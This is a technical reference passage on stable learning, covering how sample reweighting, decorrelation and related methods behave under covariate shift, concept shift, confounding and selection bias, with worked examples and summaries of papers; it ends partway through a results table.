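Without sample weights, even a flexible method can rank irrelevant covariates above relevant ones. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, trained random forests, which average many decision trees, on 1,000 samples with five Gaussian covariates. The outcome was X₁ + X₂ plus noise. The correlation was 0.5 between X₁ and X₂ and 0.8 between every other pair of covariates. The three irrelevant covariates received higher importance scores than X₁ and X₂, on average over 1,000 runs.

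This result occurs because each irrelevant covariate has a higher covariance with the outcome (0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6) than X₁ or X₂ does (1 + 0.5 = 1.5). A tree that evaluates covariates one at a time therefore tends to split on an irrelevant one first. Linear regression fits all five together and, with unlimited data, gives the three irrelevant covariates coefficients of zero.

Fröhlich and colleagues recompute the weights at each node of the tree. For each candidate covariate, they choose weights that make it independent of the others, without trying to remove the dependence among the others. This is easier than making all the covariates independent at once. They also set a minimum effective sample size. Raising it favours prediction on familiar data, while lowering it favours identifying the relevant covariates.

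### Classification with two or more classes

The averaging argument also applies to logistic regression, which models the log-odds of an outcome as a linear function of the covariates. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, is convex in the log-odds. If V is independent of S under the weights and the probability of the outcome depends on S alone, averaging the predicted log-odds over V lowers the loss. So if a finite best fit exists, its coefficient on V is zero.

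Suppose, in the three-value example, that Y is binary and equals 1 with probability 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 at S = 0, 1 and 2. By our calculation, ordinary logistic regression on S and V predicts a probability of 0.73 when V = 1 and 0.40 when V = 0, and its cross-entropy rises from 0.617 in training to 0.852 after the shift. With independence weights, the regression predicts 0.60 for everyone, and its cross-entropy is 0.673 in both distributions. The weights reduce the coefficient of V to zero, but the coefficient of S is also zero because the effect of S is symmetric around S = 1.

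The same argument extends to multinomial logistic regression, the standard linear model for several classes, which the theorems of Xu and colleagues do not cover. This model gives each class a score that is linear in the covariates, and the predicted probability of a class is proportional to the exponential of its score. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores. If V is independent of S under the weights and every class probability depends on S alone, averaging the scores over V lowers the loss unless V adds the same amount to every score. Such a shift does not change the probabilities, so the best fit makes no use of V. The argument here requires S to be a Markov blanket. As in the binary case, the model must also include an intercept for each class, and a finite best fit must exist.

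### Survival times

Fan and colleagues (2024) apply stable learning to survival data in *Stable Cox regression for survival analysis under distribution shifts*. Cox regression models the hazard, the rate at which an event such as death occurs among people still at risk. The hazard is a baseline rate multiplied by exp(β_S S + β_V V). The method estimates the coefficients by comparing each person who has an event with everyone still at risk at that moment.

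This comparison means that one person's loss depends on other people's covariates, so the averaging argument does not apply directly. The following argument, worked out for this reference, gives conditions under which exact independence weights remove V from a Cox regression:

1. Suppose V is independent of S under the weights, and the event time depends on S alone. Suppose also that censoring, the end of a person's follow-up before the event, depends on S alone and is independent of the event time given S. Then V is independent of S, the event time and the censoring time together.
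2. At any moment, V has the same weighted distribution among the people who have an event as among those still at risk, even when the latter are compared at equal values of S.
3. If β_V is zero, the comparison at each event therefore gives no reason, on average, to raise or lower it. The objective is concave, so zero is the best value.

The weights must apply to the people still at risk as well as to those who have an event. S must also determine the whole distribution of survival times, not just their mean, for step 1 to hold.

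The condition on censoring can fail even if the weights are perfect when the study begins. For example, patients with V = 1 and high S may move to another hospital early. V and S then become dependent among the patients who remain, and V can get a nonzero coefficient if the Cox model has the wrong form.

### Models that fit every training point

Weights make some errors count more than others. A model that fits every training point exactly has zero weighted squared error whatever the weights. Many predictors may fit all the points, and the training procedure then selects one of them.

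Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained neural networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each. They varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a large effect early in training, but for most ratios it had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. Penalizing the squared parameters restored some of the effect. So did batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network during training, but not dropout, which switches off random units.

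*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) later explained the result for squared error in linear models with more parameters than samples. Each step of gradient descent adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters reachable in this way fits every point. The weights affect the steps gradient descent takes, but it ends at the same parameters whatever the weights are.

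A calculation with three samples from the three-value example shows the effect. Let (S, V, Y) be (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 4), and fit a model with an intercept, S, S² and V. The true relation Y = S² fits all three points. But gradient descent from zero, with a small enough step size, reaches

predicted Y = −1/7 + (2/7)S + (6/7)S² + (1/7)V

under every choice of positive weights. The model can represent the conditional mean, yet it still uses V because three samples are too few to determine four coefficients.

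Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks and to weights that change during training, as long as those weights settle at positive values. They also show that regularization, such as a penalty on large parameters, helps only if it is strong enough to clearly worsen the fit to the training data.

For classification, *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) studies linear classifiers that can separate the classes perfectly. With exponential or logistic loss, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest training points. The weights do not change this boundary, because a weight of 3 has the same effect as including a sample three times, and copies do not move the nearest points. But the upper bound on how far the classifier is from this boundary shrinks only in proportion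 to 1/ln t after t steps, so the weights can still affect the classifier for a long time. If no linear boundary separates the classes, the weights do change the final classifier.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) attributes the weights' lack of effect on classifiers that separate the classes perfectly to the loss function. The usual losses fall exponentially as a training point gets further from the boundary. With a loss that falls polynomially, the final linear classifier depends on the weights even when the separation is perfect. In one setting with unequal class sizes, the paper proves an upper bound on the test error when the weight on the rare class is about the cube of the usual importance weight, and shows that the boundary with the largest margin has a test error of at least 1/8.

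Two recent papers describe when ordinary weighting still works. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, retrain only the last layer of a network, using more samples than that layer has parameters. Weighting remains effective, but the best weights depend on the ratio of parameters to samples. If the rare class makes up 20 per cent of the data and the ratio is 0.2, their formula for squared loss gives the rare class a relative weight of 7 instead of the usual 4. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, analyse a simplified network that can fit all its training labels. Weighting makes it learn rare classes sooner but does not change the end result, so the benefit depends on stopping early.

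These remedies were designed for unequal classes and may not suit independence weights. Stronger weights can overcorrect. In the three-value example, squaring the independence weights reverses the dependence between S and V. But the negative results of Zhai and colleagues and of Xu, Ye and Ruan apply to any fixed positive weights, including those chosen for independence.

Training a large network on weighted samples until it fits them all loses the benefit of the weights. The two-step algorithm largely avoids this problem when it has many more samples than covariates, because a linear regression then cannot fit every noisy outcome exactly. The flexible model trained afterwards on the selected variables needs no weights.

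### Features that mix stable and unstable variables

The theorems apply to the variables that the algorithm decorrelates. If those variables are mixtures of S and V, making them independent does not necessarily separate S from V.

Suppose S and V are jointly Gaussian with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the algorithm receives the features A = S + V and B = S − V. The covariance of A and B is Var(S) − Var(V) = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. The algorithm requires independent features, so equal weights already satisfy it, and S and V keep their correlation of 0.9. Theorem 5.1 still holds, but there is no feature to remove. S equals (A + B)/2, so if Y = S³, for example, both A and B belong to the minimal stable variable set.

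This does no harm in a linear regression on Gaussian data, because V's implied coefficient is zero anyway. Other distributions are less forgiving. In an example made for this reference, let A be standard normal and let B be independent of A with a Laplace distribution of variance 1, which has heavier tails. Define S = (A + B)/2 and V = (A − B)/2, and let Y = 8S³, which equals (A + B)³. Linear regression on A and B gives

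predicted Y = 6A + 9B = 15S − 3V.

The features are independent, and S and V have zero covariance, but V still has a coefficient of −3. If the algorithm received S and V themselves, independence weights would reduce that coefficient to zero.

Features can be independent even when one of them is V. If S and V are continuous, for example, one feature can be V and the other can be the percentile of S among samples with the same value of V. This percentile is uniformly distributed at every value of V, so the two features are independent. Together they determine S, so a predictor may need both.

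The averaging argument works with learned features only if each feature depends on S alone or on V alone, and the features based on S retain everything about S that affects the mean of Y. If they lose some of this information, a feature based on V may become a proxy for it, even when the weights make the features independent. Neural network training objectives do not usually enforce these conditions, so the theorems give an incomplete guarantee for deep networks trained with decorrelated features, such as those in the 2021 method by Zhang and colleagues.

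## Cases where the outcome's conditional distribution changes

The reweighting theorems assume covariate shift, in which the distribution of Y given X stays fixed. Under concept shift, that distribution changes. If the relation between Y and the stable variables changes too, no predictor fixed in advance is guaranteed to stay accurate. If that relation holds but the relation between Y and the full set of covariates changes, a stable predictor exists, but decorrelation is not designed to find it.

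In the examples below, the analyst hopes to rely on the relation between covariate S and Y, while the relation between covariate V and Y may change. V can still belong to the minimal stable variable set, because that set is defined using only the training distribution. Examples and figures are original to this report unless the text names a source.

### When the relation between Y and S changes

Suppose that in the three-value example Y is S² in training and S² + 1 at test, perhaps because a second hospital measures the outcome differently. A curve fitted to S alone has no error in training and a mean squared error of 1 at test. Dropping V does not prevent this error, and the training data contain no evidence of the change.

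If the mean of Y given X moves by at most δ between training and test at every value of X, keeping the training predictor adds at most δ² to the test error. No other fixed predictor has a better guarantee when the mean can move either way, because a predictor that differs from the training mean by d can be wrong by d + δ. Shen and colleagues allow a small concept shift of this kind, in which the mean of Y can move by at most twice the limit on their misspecification term. A larger change requires outcome data from the new environment or knowledge of how it differs.

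### An unobserved confounder

Let U be a fair coin that nobody records, independent of S, and let

Y = S + 2U.

A covariate V equals U with probability 0.9 and has no effect on Y. For example, U might be an illness that doctors do not record, and V might be the ward where the patient stays.

V is a good guide to U in training, so the mean of Y depends on it:

E[Y|S, V] = S + 0.2 + 1.6V.

The minimal stable variable set is therefore {S, V}. S and V are already independent, so SRDO's exact weights are all 1, and V keeps its coefficient of 1.6. The linear model is correct here, so misspecification does not cause the problem.

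The regression's mean squared error is 0.36 in training. If the hospital reorganizes its wards so that V equals U with probability 0.1 at test, the error rises to 2.92. The predictor S + 1, which ignores V, has an error of 1 in both cases. If V equals U with probability r at test, the regression's error is 3.24 − 3.2r, so including V reduces the error only when r is above 0.7.

This is concept shift, even though the distribution of Y given S stays the same. A change in the distribution of U alone also produces concept shift. Suppose P(U = 1) rises from 0.5 in training to 0.9, while V still equals U with probability 0.9. The probability that U = 1 then rises from 0.9 to 0.988 when V = 1, and from 0.1 to 0.5 when V = 0. As a result, the mean of Y given both covariates rises from S + 1.8 to S + 1.98 when V = 1, and from S + 0.2 to S + 1 when V = 0.

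| Change at test | Error of S + 0.2 + 1.6V | Error of S + 1 | Lowest possible error with S and V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| V equals U with probability 0.1 | 2.92 | 1 | 0.36 |
| P(U = 1) rises to 0.9 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.22 |

When the illness becomes more common, the regression with V does better than the one with S alone, because the mean of Y given S changes to S + 1.8 and V reflects part of that change. Whether to drop V therefore depends on which part of the system will change, and the training data do not contain that information.

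### Whether Y given S or Y given X stays fixed

Papers on stable learning state the invariance they need in two ways. Xu and colleagues hold P(Y|X) fixed, while the 2018 paper by Kuang and colleagues holds P(Y|S) fixed. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* uses both. In its introduction, P(Y|S) stays the same while P(Y|V) may change, but its formal problem statement holds P(Y|X) fixed.

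The two phrasings agree if, in every environment, V adds no information about Y once S is known, because P(Y|S) and P(Y|X) are then equal. This is true, for example, in the model Y = f(S) + ε if the equation holds and ε is independent of X in both training and test.

Suppose we know only that V contributes nothing in training. If the distribution of Y given X is the same in training and at test, then V must also contribute nothing at test, so the distribution of Y given S is the same too. But the distribution of Y given S can stay the same while the distribution of Y given X changes. This happens if V is unrelated to U in training but equals U with probability 0.9 at test. The predictor S + 1 keeps its error of 1, but it is no longer optimal, because a predictor that also used V could reach 0.36.

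If V affects the spread of Y but not its mean, as X₂ does in the earlier example, then keeping the distribution of Y given X fixed also fixes the mean of Y given S, but the rest of the distribution of Y given S can still change.

The phrasings lead to different conclusions in the confounder example. The distribution of Y given X changes when the wards are reorganized, so the case falls outside the formal problem and the theorems do not apply. A reader of the SVI paper's introduction might still expect the algorithm to drop V, because the relation of Y to S stays the same and S therefore fits the introduction's description of a stable variable.

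### Why weights on the covariates cannot remove confounding

Other weights do no better than equal weights. Reweighting the covariates does not change E[Y|S, V], which the linear regression represents exactly, so every positive weighting gives V a coefficient of 1.6.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) proves a similar result for imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. Its example has an exposed route, which succeeds only in calm weather, and a sheltered one, which succeeds three times in four. The expert takes whichever route it is facing. The imitator cannot observe this direction, but it has a compass that wind deflects.

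In training, the wind blows a quarter of the time. The expert takes the exposed route in 60 per cent of cases with one compass reading and the sheltered route in 86 per cent of cases with the other, so the most accurate copy of the expert follows the compass. That copy succeeds in 68.8 per cent of attempts in training, but only 39.6 per cent when the wind blows three quarters of the time. Always taking the sheltered route would then succeed in 75 per cent. Recalculating the example for this report gives the same figures.

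Their Proposition 1 is that the compass-following policy minimizes the expected copying error under every weighting of the observations. This follows because a policy that is the most accurate choice at each observation is also the most accurate on any weighted average of them. The same holds when a method optimizes for the worst case over many weightings. The proposition appears in supplementary material that may not have been peer reviewed, but the argument is correct. The paper also concludes that the existing methods it lists must all return the compass-following policy. That conclusion requires every observation to have a weight above zero, since otherwise other policies can tie with the compass-following one.

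The proof requires every observation to occur in training, and a policy that can choose its action separately at each one. It therefore does not cover a misspecified regression, whose coefficients do depend on the weights. For linear regression with an intercept, a short calculation fills much of this gap. Let V be binary, let the weights make V independent of S, and write m(S, V) for the mean of Y given both. The coefficient of V is then the difference between the weighted means of Y at V = 1 and V = 0, which equals

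E_w[m(S, 1) − m(S, 0)].

If confounding makes this difference positive at every value of S, no independence weights can reduce the coefficient to zero. If the difference is positive at some values and negative at others, some weights may bring the average to zero, but optimizing only for independence does not favor those weights.

### A covariate caused by the outcome

Unstable covariates can also be effects of the outcome, such as a treatment that doctors give or a code that a clerk enters after diagnosis. Machine-learning papers call prediction from effects anticausal. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two binary covariates, S and V. S is a fair coin, and the outcome Y equals S with probability 0.75. V is an effect of Y and equals it with probability 0.8 in one training environment and 0.9 in another, or 0.85 when the analyst pools them in equal shares.

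S and V are dependent in this case, because both are linked to Y. The independence weights are 0.74 for samples where they agree and 1.54 for the others. Weighted least squares gives

predicted Y = 0.06 + 0.29S + 0.60V.

Even with perfect weights, V, an effect of the outcome Y, gets about twice the coefficient of S, a cause of Y. Ordinary regression gives the same coefficients, because the mean of Y happens to be exactly linear in S and V. If V equals Y with probability 0.1 at test, the regression's mean squared error rises from 0.109 to 0.492, while that of a predictor based on S alone stays at 0.188. When used as a classifier with a threshold of one half, the regression always predicts the value of V, so its accuracy falls from 85 to 10 per cent.

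V, an effect of the outcome Y, remains useful if only the distribution of S changes. Y still depends on S in the same way, and V on Y in the same way, so the distribution of Y given both covariates stays fixed and the change is a covariate shift.

The frequency of the outcome can also change for reasons unrelated to the covariates. Suppose a diagnostic test V is right 90 per cent of the time for sick and healthy people alike. If half of the people tested are sick, a positive result means a 90 per cent probability of illness. If only 10 per cent are sick, that probability falls to 50 per cent, although the test is just as accurate. An analyst who knows both frequencies can correct the prediction by multiplying the predicted odds of illness by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old, which is 1/9 here.

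### Selection on the outcome

The way researchers collect a dataset can link V to Y even if neither influences the other. Let Y and V be independent fair coin flips. A pair enters the dataset with probability 0.9 if they match and 0.1 if they do not. In the resulting data, P(Y = 1|V = 1) = 0.9.

Least squares on these data predicts 0.1 + 0.8V. Its mean squared error is 0.09 in the selected data and 0.41 in the full population, where always predicting 0.5 would give 0.25. There is only one covariate, so there is no correlation between covariates to remove. Weights of 5/9 for matching pairs and 5 for the others would undo the selection, but they depend on Y, so they are not weighting functions in the sense of stable learning.

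This problem is likely in hospital data. Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2026) note in *DISCO* that hospitalization can make risk factors and diseases associated even when no mechanism links them. If a risk factor and a disease each make admission more likely, their relation among inpatients differs from that in the population.

Selection that depends only on the covariates does not cause concept shift. By Bayes' rule,

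P(Y|X, selected) = P(Y|X) · P(selected|X, Y) / P(selected|X),

and the last two factors cancel if the chance of selection does not depend on Y once X is known.

Selecting on Y can easily be confused with selecting on its predictable part, f(S). Let S be a fair coin, let Y equal S with probability 0.75, and let V be another fair coin, independent of both. The mean of Y given S is f(S) = 0.25 + 0.5S.

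- If a sample enters with probability 0.9 when V is on the same side as f(S), meaning V = S, and 0.1 otherwise, then S and V have a correlation of 0.8 in the selected data. The mean of Y still depends only on S, and V's coefficient is zero.
- If a sample enters with probability 0.9 when V = Y and 0.1 otherwise, V's coefficient is 0.71 and that of S is 0.21. Independence weights leave both coefficients as they are.

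Selecting on Y also selects on the noise in Y, and V then carries information about that noise. Without noise, Y would equal f(S), so selecting on Y would be the same as selecting on f(S). The simulations in the DWR paper select on f(S) and unstable variables, so they involve only covariate shift.

### What pooled data cannot identify

Selecting on V = Y in this way produces exactly the same distribution as making V an effect of Y that equals Y with probability 0.9. No algorithm given only the pooled samples can distinguish the two explanations. V is unreliable in both, but the same distribution may also have an explanation in which V is the reliable variable.

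The example from Lin and colleagues shows this. Suppose instead that V is the fair coin, Y equals V with probability 0.85, and S is an effect of Y that equals Y with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other (0.75 in the pooled data). The pooled distribution of S, V and Y is the same as before. A classifier that follows V now keeps its accuracy of 85 per cent, while the accuracy of one that follows S can fall from 75 to 10 per cent.

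Their Theorem 1 generalizes the example. They define invariant features as the direct causes of Y and call the other features spurious. The data come from several environments, without environment labels. The theorem states that for any such distribution with P(X_s, Y) ≠ 0, where X_s stands for the spurious features, another causal process generates the same distribution but has a different set of invariant features, including at least one that was spurious in the original process.

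The proof relies on the fact that a joint distribution can be generated in any order. With a single invariant feature X_v:

1. Draw X_s from its own distribution, and treat it as the cause.
2. Draw Y from its distribution given X_s, using a new independent noise variable.
3. Draw X_v from its distribution given Y and X_s, using another.

With several invariant features, the construction exchanges one of them for X_s and keeps the rest.

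The paper does not explain the condition P(X_s, Y) ≠ 0 further. Read literally, it requires positive probability, and the proof needs little more than that the conditional distributions exist. But if X_s were independent of Y, the new "cause" in the single-feature construction would have no effect on Y, so the condition may be meant to require dependence.

This theorem is compatible with the uniqueness of the minimal stable variable set, which the pooled distribution does determine, because the two results concern different targets. In the three-value example, the construction gives a process in which V causes Y and S is an effect of both. The distribution alone cannot exclude that process. Xu and colleagues do not try to exclude it, because they make the extra assumption of covariate shift, under which Y given X stays fixed and {S} is optimal whichever process generated the data.

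Lin and colleagues tested the ambiguity in 2022 with images of handwritten digits in two colours. In one dataset the digit's shape determines the label and colour is an effect of the label. In the other, the roles are reversed. The spurious feature matches the label in only 10 per cent of test images. The table gives the test accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Environment labels | Shape determines the label | Colour determines the label |
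|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL, which infers the environments | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| LfF, which emphasizes samples a simple model gets wrong | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| IRM, which compares environments | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Standard training on the determining feature alone | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |

Each method without labels did well on at most one dataset. EIIL first trains an ordinary model and assumes that this model relies on the spurious feature, which is correct when shape determines the label but not when colour does. The test did not include stable learning, but the regression above suggests that if an algorithm received shape and colour as two clean variables, exact independence weights would leave colour with the larger coefficient in both datasets, as in standard training.

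### Environment labels

An environment label records where or when each sample was collected. Suppose V equals U with probability 0.9 in one hospital and 0.7 in another. Separate regressions give V a coefficient of 1.6 in the first hospital and 0.8 in the second, while S has a coefficient of 1 in both. Comparing them shows that V is unstable, which no regression on the pooled data could show.

The result of this comparison depends on what differs between the hospitals. If V equals U with probability 0.9 in both, their regressions agree and V looks stable. If the illness U is also more common in one hospital, with P(U = 1) at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the best predictor based on S alone is S + 1.8 there and S + 1 in the other, which counts against S.

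Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method with labels in the table, looks for features on which a single predictor is optimal in every training environment. More recent work combines this idea with reweighting. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives difficult samples more weight within each environment but keeps the environments' overall shares fixed, then compares the environments using the same weights.

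In the hardest simulation, a spurious feature agreed with the label in 99.9 and 90 per cent of samples in the two training environments, but in only 20 and 0.1 per cent at test. The features also became noisier. Accuracy on the worst group was 68.4 per cent when the weights applied to both prediction and the comparison of environments, and 60.5 per cent when they applied only to prediction. The method had environment labels in this test, so the gain comes from using them better and does not remove the need for them.

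### Auxiliary variables in place of labels

Many datasets lack environment labels but record other facts about each sample, such as its date or location. The ZIN method uses such an auxiliary variable, Z, to divide the samples into groups. It searches for the grouping in which separate predictors for each group improve most on a shared predictor, then selects features for which even this grouping gives little improvement.

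The theory needs two conditions, which Lin and colleagues state in terms of conditional entropy, the uncertainty about Y that remains once other variables are known:

- For every grouping based on Z, knowing the group does not reduce the uncertainty about Y once the invariant features are known.
- For every spurious feature, some grouping based on Z does reduce the uncertainty about Y, by at least a fixed amount, once that feature is known.

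Under three further assumptions and a suitable penalty strength, ZIN selects exactly the invariant features. The conditions are also necessary. If knowing the group improves the prediction even when the invariant features are known, ZIN does not select the correct set. If some spurious feature looks the same across groups under every grouping, ZIN ranks a set that includes it above the correct set, because the feature improves the prediction without increasing the penalty.

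The necessary conditions rule out some convenient choices of Z. Z cannot be a direct cause or effect of Y, because it would then contain information about Y that the invariant features lack. A grouping based on X and Y can fail for the same reason, since the group may reveal the outcome. Lin and colleagues place EIIL in this category because it can assign every sample to a group independently.

ZIN also assumes that each feature carries information about Y that the other features do not. V in the three-value example violates this assumption because it adds no information about Y beyond what S provides. Lin and colleagues suggest removing such features beforehand with a variable selection method. Stable learning could serve as that method when its own conditions hold, and ZIN could then handle covariates such as V in the confounder example.

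In the 2022 experiments, ZIN's accuracy depended heavily on what it was given as Z. One task was to tell from a photograph whether a person was smiling, in data constructed so that smiling correlated with gender. ZIN received annotations such as "young" or "eyeglasses", but not gender. With one annotation, its accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6 per cent, the same as standard training. With four it was 63.5 per cent and with seven 67.3 per cent, compared with 75.0 per cent for IRM with environments based on gender. In a separate task, classifying land cover from satellite data, accuracy on a new continent was 66.1 per cent with location as Z and 62.5 per cent with climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that climate itself helps to predict land cover, which violates the condition on invariant features.

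### A confounder measured in training

If the training data record U, an analyst can break its link with V directly. In the confounder example, weights of P(V)/P(V|U) are 5/9 where V equals U and 5 where it does not. These weights make V independent of both S and U, and weighted least squares then gives S + 1. The analyst does not need to know U at test time. The weighting reduces the effective sample size to 36 per cent of n. The analyst must also decide that the link between U and V is what will change, because S + 1 is the worse predictor if P(U = 1) changes instead.

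In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) study a similar problem in which the confounder is the source of the data. For example, researchers may select notes from one clinic because many of them mention substance abuse. A classifier can learn to recognize the clinic's writing style and predict a mention more often for its notes. When the clinic later supplies ordinary notes, the classifier overestimates how many mention substance abuse.

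As a remedy, Tan and colleagues require the prediction to be independent of the source Z given the true outcome Y. Changing the mix of sources at a given Y then doesn't change the distribution of predictions at that Y, so the average error stays the same if P(Y) does, which they state as an assumption. Z must also be known during training and validation, though not at test. In their experiments, removing the correlation between Z and Y from the training data remained a strong baseline. This is also a form of reweighting or resampling, but it uses Y and Z, whereas stable learning uses only X.

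Kavak and colleagues derive the same criterion from causal graphs in which the outcome produces the input data, as a disease produces the signs visible in a scan. They prove that it blocks the effects of measured confounders, selection and unwanted intermediate variables. This requires every value of the bias variable to occur with every value of Y. If no waterbird appears on land, for example, a model cannot learn from the data to separate the bird from its background. Hidden confounders can still bias the prediction.

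The criterion depends on the causal direction. In the confounder example, S is a cause of Y and S = Y − 2U, so given Y, S determines U. The criterion would therefore reject the stable predictor S + 1. The proposition by Tan and colleagues also covers some cases in which covariates cause the outcome, but only if changing Z would leave each sample's Y unchanged. Changing U in the example would change Y, so the proposition does not apply.

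### Proxies, instruments and causal graphs

If nobody measured U, a proxy may help. Suppose a blood test W equals U with probability 0.8, independently of V. If this and P(U = 1) both stay the same at test, the predictor S + 0.4 + 1.2W has an error of 0.64 in every environment, compared with 1 for S alone. But V, the ward, is also a proxy for U, and a better one in training, so the analyst has to know that W will keep its relation to U and that V will not.

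Kavak and colleagues describe proximal causal inference, which uses proxies to correct for a hidden confounder, as a complement to their own approach when valid proxies exist. According to Tan and colleagues, a change in the relation between a hidden confounder and the outcome is mathematically intractable to identify without a proxy.

Tagor and colleagues review two other approaches from imitation learning. The first uses an instrumental variable, which influences a covariate but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome, to estimate the covariate's own effect on the outcome. In the confounder example, the estimated effect of V would be zero. The second infers the hidden variable from sequences of observations. They say that instruments typically require the confounding to be additive or limited in time, while inferring the hidden variable can require dynamics whose long-run averages do not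 depend on the starting point.

Their own method assumes that the analyst knows the causal graph, and uses it to decide which observations the imitator may rely on. In the route example, the graph rules out using the compass. The researchers built simulated control tasks with hidden confounders to test their two algorithms, which averaged 90 per cent of the expert's success rate. Methods that used all the observations failed almost completely.

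Selecting the right variables does not solve the problem of poor overlap between training and test data. An earlier algorithm that used the correct variables to imitate the expert directly reached 88.9 per cent of the expert's success rate in a medium-sized maze but 71.2 per cent in a large one. In the large maze, small errors took it to places that the demonstrations did not cover.

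## Simulations that test the theorems

In a simulation, researchers know which covariates are stable and can make sure that only the distribution of X changes, so they can test whether the theorems' results still hold with estimated weights, finite samples and misspecified models. Peng Cui co-authored SRDO, DWR and every paper discussed here, so none is an independent check. Calculations without a named source are this reference's own.

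### How the environments are made

Xu and colleagues use ten covariates, five stable and five unstable, and set Y = f(S) + noise. In the starting population, V is independent of S. To create an environment, they keep or discard samples depending on how close certain unstable variables lie to f(S). For one such variable V, the chance of keeping a sample is

|r|^(−10 · |f(S) − V|)

when the bias rate r is positive. When r is negative, V changes sign in the formula, so V ends up close to −f(S). Two of the five unstable variables are biased in this way, and their probabilities multiply.

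A higher |r| strengthens the link between V and f(S). At r = 2.5, a sample in which V differs from f(S) by 0.1 is 40 per cent as likely to be selected as one in which they match exactly, and a sample in which they differ by 1 is about 1/9,500 as likely. Xu and colleagues train in one environment, with r between 1.5 and 3.0, and test in ten, with r at ±1.3, ±1.5, ±2, ±2.5 and ±3. The negative values reverse the link between V and the outcome in half of the test environments.

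The chance of keeping a sample depends on the covariates but not on the noise in Y, so the training and test data differ by covariate shift. That chance is never zero, so they also have the same support, but the overlap is very thin. A sample with f(S) = 1 and V = −1 is typical of a reversed environment, but at r = 2.5 it is about 90 million times less likely to enter the training data than a sample whose V matches f(S) exactly. No realistic training set would contain one, so even a flexible model has to extrapolate.

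*Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (SVI) uses the same design with an exponent of 5 instead of 10, and biases one covariate in ten. With the smaller exponent, a bias rate of 2.5 affects each biased variable as strongly as a rate of 1.58 does in the paper by Xu and colleagues. The SVI experiments use deliberately misspecified models, because otherwise ordinary regression or an ordinary network could find the stable variables directly. They fit a linear model to an outcome that contains the product S₁S₂S₃, and a network with 10 hidden units to data generated by a network with 100.

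### What the average over environments rewards

The papers report the mean and standard deviation of the error across the test environments. The balance between normal and reversed environments affects how to read both.

In the starting population, V is symmetric around zero and independent of S. The environment with rate −r is therefore a mirror image of the one with rate r: S has the same distribution, and V has the opposite sign. Take a predictor of the form h(S) + bV. Whatever V contributes to its accuracy in one environment, it takes away in the other, and the average squared error over the two is

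E[(Y − h(S))²] + b²E[V²].

When the environments come in such pairs, the average squared error is lowest at b = 0 for any h, so a linear term in V can only raise it.

With a different mix of test environments, using V could lower the mean error. In the three-value example, the regression with V has an error of 0.148 in the training environment and 0.457 in the reversed one, while the line in S alone has an error of 0.222 in both. Dropping V gives the lower mean error only if more than 24 per cent of the test environments are reversed.

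A predictor that ignores V has the same expected error at r and −r, so its spread comes only from changes in the distribution of S. A small spread therefore suggests that a predictor makes little use of V, but it does not show that the predictor is accurate.

### Ranking the stable variables

In the simulations by Xu and colleagues, f(S) is a linear combination of the five stable variables plus a nonlinear term, which is either S₁S₂S₃/4 or the output of a small random network applied to S₁, S₂ and S₃. Each training set has 10,000 samples. Before selection, neighbouring stable variables are weakly correlated (0.24) and the others are uncorrelated.

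The five stable variables come first in all eight SRDO rankings the paper lists, which cover both outcomes at training rates of 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0. A network trained on those five variables also had the lowest test error, although small networks and finite samples could explain that result too.

The top five appear in order of the absolute size of their linear coefficients. S₃ (1) always comes first, followed by S₂ and S₅ (2/3) and then S₁ and S₄ (1/3). SRDO is thus recovering the linear part of the outcome. In the polynomial case there is little else to recover, because before selection the product term's variance is only about 2.5 per cent of the linear part's. Xu and colleagues did not test an outcome that is purely a product, the case in which Theorem 5.2 fails.

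The rankings also suggest that the weights are imperfect. In six of the eight, the two biased variables, V₄ and V₅, rank sixth and seventh, directly behind the stable ones. If the weights had removed all dependence, the five unstable variables would be interchangeable, and V₄ and V₅ would take those two places only one time in ten.

On average over repeated runs, SRDO and DWR selected the stable variables more accurately than eight other methods, including the lasso, random forests and mutual information. All the methods tended to do worse as the training bias increased. DWR failed to find the stable variables when the bias was strong and the outcome contained the random network, while SRDO did much better. Xu and colleagues attribute this to DWR's reliance on linear correlation. As expected, DWR worked well with the polynomial outcome, which is close to linear.

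Xu and colleagues kept the top five variables from each ranking, which made these tests somewhat easier for the methods because five is the true number. An analyst with real data would not know that number.

### Direct prediction with correlated stable variables

The SVI experiments are harder in one respect, because every pair of stable variables has a correlation of 0.9 before selection. DWR and SRDO predict directly with the weighted regression, whereas SVI uses weights and random gates to select variables, then fits a new model on the selected ones.

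The table shows root-mean-square errors from the SVI paper at a training rate of 2.5, averaged over ten training sets. The noise in Y has a standard deviation of 0.3, so no predictor can be expected to have an error below 0.3.

| Method | Mean, n = 1,000 | Spread | Worst | Mean, n = 2,000 | Spread | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.435 | 0.084 | 0.572 | 0.428 | 0.084 | 0.554 |
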